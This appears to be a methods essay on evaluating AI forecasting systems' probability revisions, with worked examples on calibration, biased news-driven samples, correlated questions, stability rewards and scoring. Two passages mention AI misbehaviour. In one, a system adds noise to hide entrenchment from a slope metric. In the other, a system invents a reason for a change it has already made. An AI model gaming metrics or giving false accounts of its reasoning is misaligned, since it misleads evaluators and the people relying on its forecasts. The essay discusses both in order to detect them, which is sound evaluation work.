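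An evaluator can tell a genuine repair from a recurring correction by recording the date of the repair and separately testing the answers given before and after it. A genuine repair should happen once. If the system again gives probabilities of 0.9 on new questions and lowers them to 0.7 a week later, it hasn't learned anything that helps the people who read its first answers.

The evaluator should also check that the record justified the repair. If a system says 0.9 on ten questions and seven events happen, that may be bad luck, since a perfectly calibrated system would get seven or fewer about 7% of the time. Seventy out of a hundred would be very strong evidence of overconfidence, provided the events were independent.

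### Samples chosen because news broke

Suppose the treaty system's current probability is 0.40, and it assigns a 20% chance to a breakthrough in the talks this month. A breakthrough would raise its probability to 0.80, and a month without one would lower it to 0.30. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.40, which matches its current probability. If an evaluator collects only cases in which a breakthrough made the news, every revision in the sample will be +0.40. The sample leaves out the 80% of months without a breakthrough, when the probability fell, so the system will wrongly seem to have ignored an obvious upward trend.

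Yuan and colleagues chose their test dates partly by finding when someone had commented on a Metaculus question. They then searched for articles from the week before and kept the one that best matched the comment. This is a sensible way to find relevant news, and it doesn't invalidate their comparison of the models with a crowd, since both were compared on the same dates. But such a sample is unsuitable for testing whether revisions average zero. For that, the evaluator has to fix the dates in advance and keep those with little or no news.

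A search engine can select news in a similar way. People write about a possible invasion because they think it is worth discussing, and a search for "invasion" will find their articles whether or not an invasion is likely. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how more news can make models' forecasts less accurate, tried a prompt warning that coverage of a possibility "is not evidence that it will happen". *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because models anchored on rumors. A system that reads five articles about a possible invasion and keeps its credence at 0.40 may be right, but a check that rewards changing credences in response to new articles would lower its score.

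### Many questions about one event

Suppose an evaluator has forty questions that all depend on the committee's vote, such as whether parliament will ratify by June, whether it will ratify by September, and whether the foreign minister will keep her job. Approval raises the system's probability for each by 0.30, and refusal would have lowered it by 0.30. All forty revisions therefore reflect one vote that could easily have gone the other way. If the evaluator treats them as independent, the average revision has a standard error of 0.30 ÷ √40, or 0.047, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that a rise of 0.30 is more than six standard errors from zero.

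The same thing happens to a lesser degree when revisions are only partly related. If there are ten events with forty questions on each, and revisions about the same event have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 revisions carry about as much information as roughly 20 independent ones (400 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.5)). Yuan and colleagues' 1,613 pairs include some questions several times with different news, so there are fewer separate events than pairs.

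The evaluator can allow for this by drawing whole events at random, rather than single answers, when estimating the margin of error. Akke and colleagues drew whole searches in this way. They had thousands of pieces of reasoning, but noted that the seven datasets determined the effective sample size for comparing performance.

### A different question or a different model

On Monday a user asks whether parliament will ratify the treaty by December. On Friday the same user asks whether the treaty will enter into force by December, which also requires other countries to ratify. Answers of 0.70 and 0.50 would be consistent, even if no news arrived in between.

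The meaning of a question can also change while its wording stays the same. Nechepurenko examined 32 Polymarket markets linked to documented cases of insider trading and couldn't classify 14 of them, because words such as "strike" and "custody" left it unclear what would count. If the operator of such a market announces on Wednesday that a drone attack counts as a strike, a forecaster may be right to move from 0.30 to 0.60 even though nothing new has happened in the war. The evaluator should save the full resolution rules with each answer, including later clarifications.

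A new model version causes a similar confusion. Suppose the old version gave 0.40 on Monday's documents and the new version gives 0.70 on Friday's. The evaluator can also run the new version on Monday's documents. If that gives 0.50, the change of model accounts for 0.10 of the rise and the new documents for 0.20. This comparison works only if the new version's training data doesn't cover that week.

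### What a reward for stability does

A developer who is tired of explaining revisions to customers might train the system to make smaller ones. Suppose the reward penalizes both the squared error of each answer and the square of its change from the last answer, with equal weight. After the committee approves the treaty, the evidence supports 0.70 and the last answer was 0.40. For an answer q, the expected penalty is

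0.21 + (q − 0.70)² + (q − 0.40)².

The lowest value is at q = 0.55, which is halfway. If there is no more news and the developer applies the same penalty next time, the best answer moves halfway again, to 0.625, and then to 0.6625.

| | Revises fully | Moves halfway each time |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers after approval | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.55, 0.625, 0.6625 |
| Expected Brier scores | 0.210, 0.210, 0.210 | 0.233, 0.216, 0.211 |
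| Largest change | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Sum of squared changes | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The second system's answers are worse on every date, even though it looks steadier by either measure of change. Its revisions are also predictable, because each one is in the same direction as the last and half the size. An exporter who signs a contract only when ratification is more than 60% likely would sign at once if relying on the first system. An exporter relying on the second would wait for another forecast and might lose the deal.

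A slope test can catch this, but only if it covers the right dates. If refusal should take the system to 0.10, it will answer 0.25 and then 0.175. The possible first answers after the vote, 0.55 and 0.25, average to Monday's 0.40, so the test finds no foreseeable drift between Monday and the first answer. Between the first answer and the second, 0.55 rises by 0.075 and 0.25 falls by 0.075, which gives a slope of +0.5.

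Training directly on the slope would be safer than rewarding small changes, but it has its own loopholes. He and colleagues suggest training on their score, and they would count it as new evidence for the score if the Brier score also improved. The Brier condition is important because a system that never revises has a slope of zero, and a system that becomes more entrenched can hide this by adding noise, which lowers the uncorrected slope again.

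### A better check

When the treaty system answers 0.55 on Friday instead of the planned 0.70, an evaluator looking for a fault should first check that the question's wording, deadline and resolution rules, and the model version, were the same on both days. The log should list what the system had read, including whether it could see its earlier answers. If any of these changed, the evaluator can rerun the system with only that change reversed.

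Next, the evaluator should measure the noise by asking both questions again in separate sessions with the original documents. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.08, the difference between two of them has a standard error of 0.11, so a gap of 0.15 could easily be noise. Averaging ten answers to each question reduces the standard error to 0.036. If the averages still differ by 0.15, noise is no longer a good explanation.

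Friday's average is worth comparing with Monday's conditional probability of 0.70 only then. For questions with deadlines, the evaluator should also have asked on Monday what the system would answer if nothing happened by a certain date. Otherwise, if a month passes and nothing happens, the evaluator has no earlier answer to compare with the system's new one.

If a gap remains, the evaluator should ask the system what changed. Ye and colleagues' forecasting agent keeps a notebook in a useful format for this. It lists each piece of evidence with its date, the outcome it supports or rules out, and whether it is active or superseded. In their example, a regulator's formal review supersedes an early rumor of approval. They instruct the agent to move its probability only as far as the active evidence justifies. The treaty system's notebook might show that a party had announced its opposition,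 or that the system had noticed a voting rule or a possibility it had missed on Monday.

A system can invent a reason for a change it has already made, so the evaluator should test the explanation. If the system attributes the change to the party's announcement, the evaluator can delete the announcement from Friday's documents and ask again. An answer close to 0.70 would support the explanation. If the answer stays at 0.55, something else caused the change.

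Finally, the evaluator should score every dated forecast once the outcomes are known. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that people often judge election forecasts by the last one, published on the morning of the vote. It raises the problem of comparing a model that gives 70% and later 30% with one that gives 30% throughout. Their last forecasts are equally good. If 30% was right all along, their first forecasts have expected Brier scores of 0.37 and 0.21 (lower is better), so scoring both dates reveals the difference without penalizing the change itself. If the evidence did support 70% at first, the model that changed would have the better expected score.

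The evaluator should compare forecasts made equally far ahead, because forecasting gets easier as the event approaches. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* groups its Brier scores by the time left before resolution. Some language models beat the market price at longer range, but the market price was the most accurate close to the event, when it reflected breaking news faster than the models' forecasts did. This difference would be lost in a single average over all dates.

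An evaluator can use the same scores to check whether a system's departures from its plans are improvements, by scoring both the planned answer and the given answer on every question where they differ. If the plan was 0.70, the system answered 0.55, and 0.55 was the correct probability, the given answer has an expected advantage of 0.0225 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a single question. The expected advantage would reach two standard errors after around 180 independent questions.
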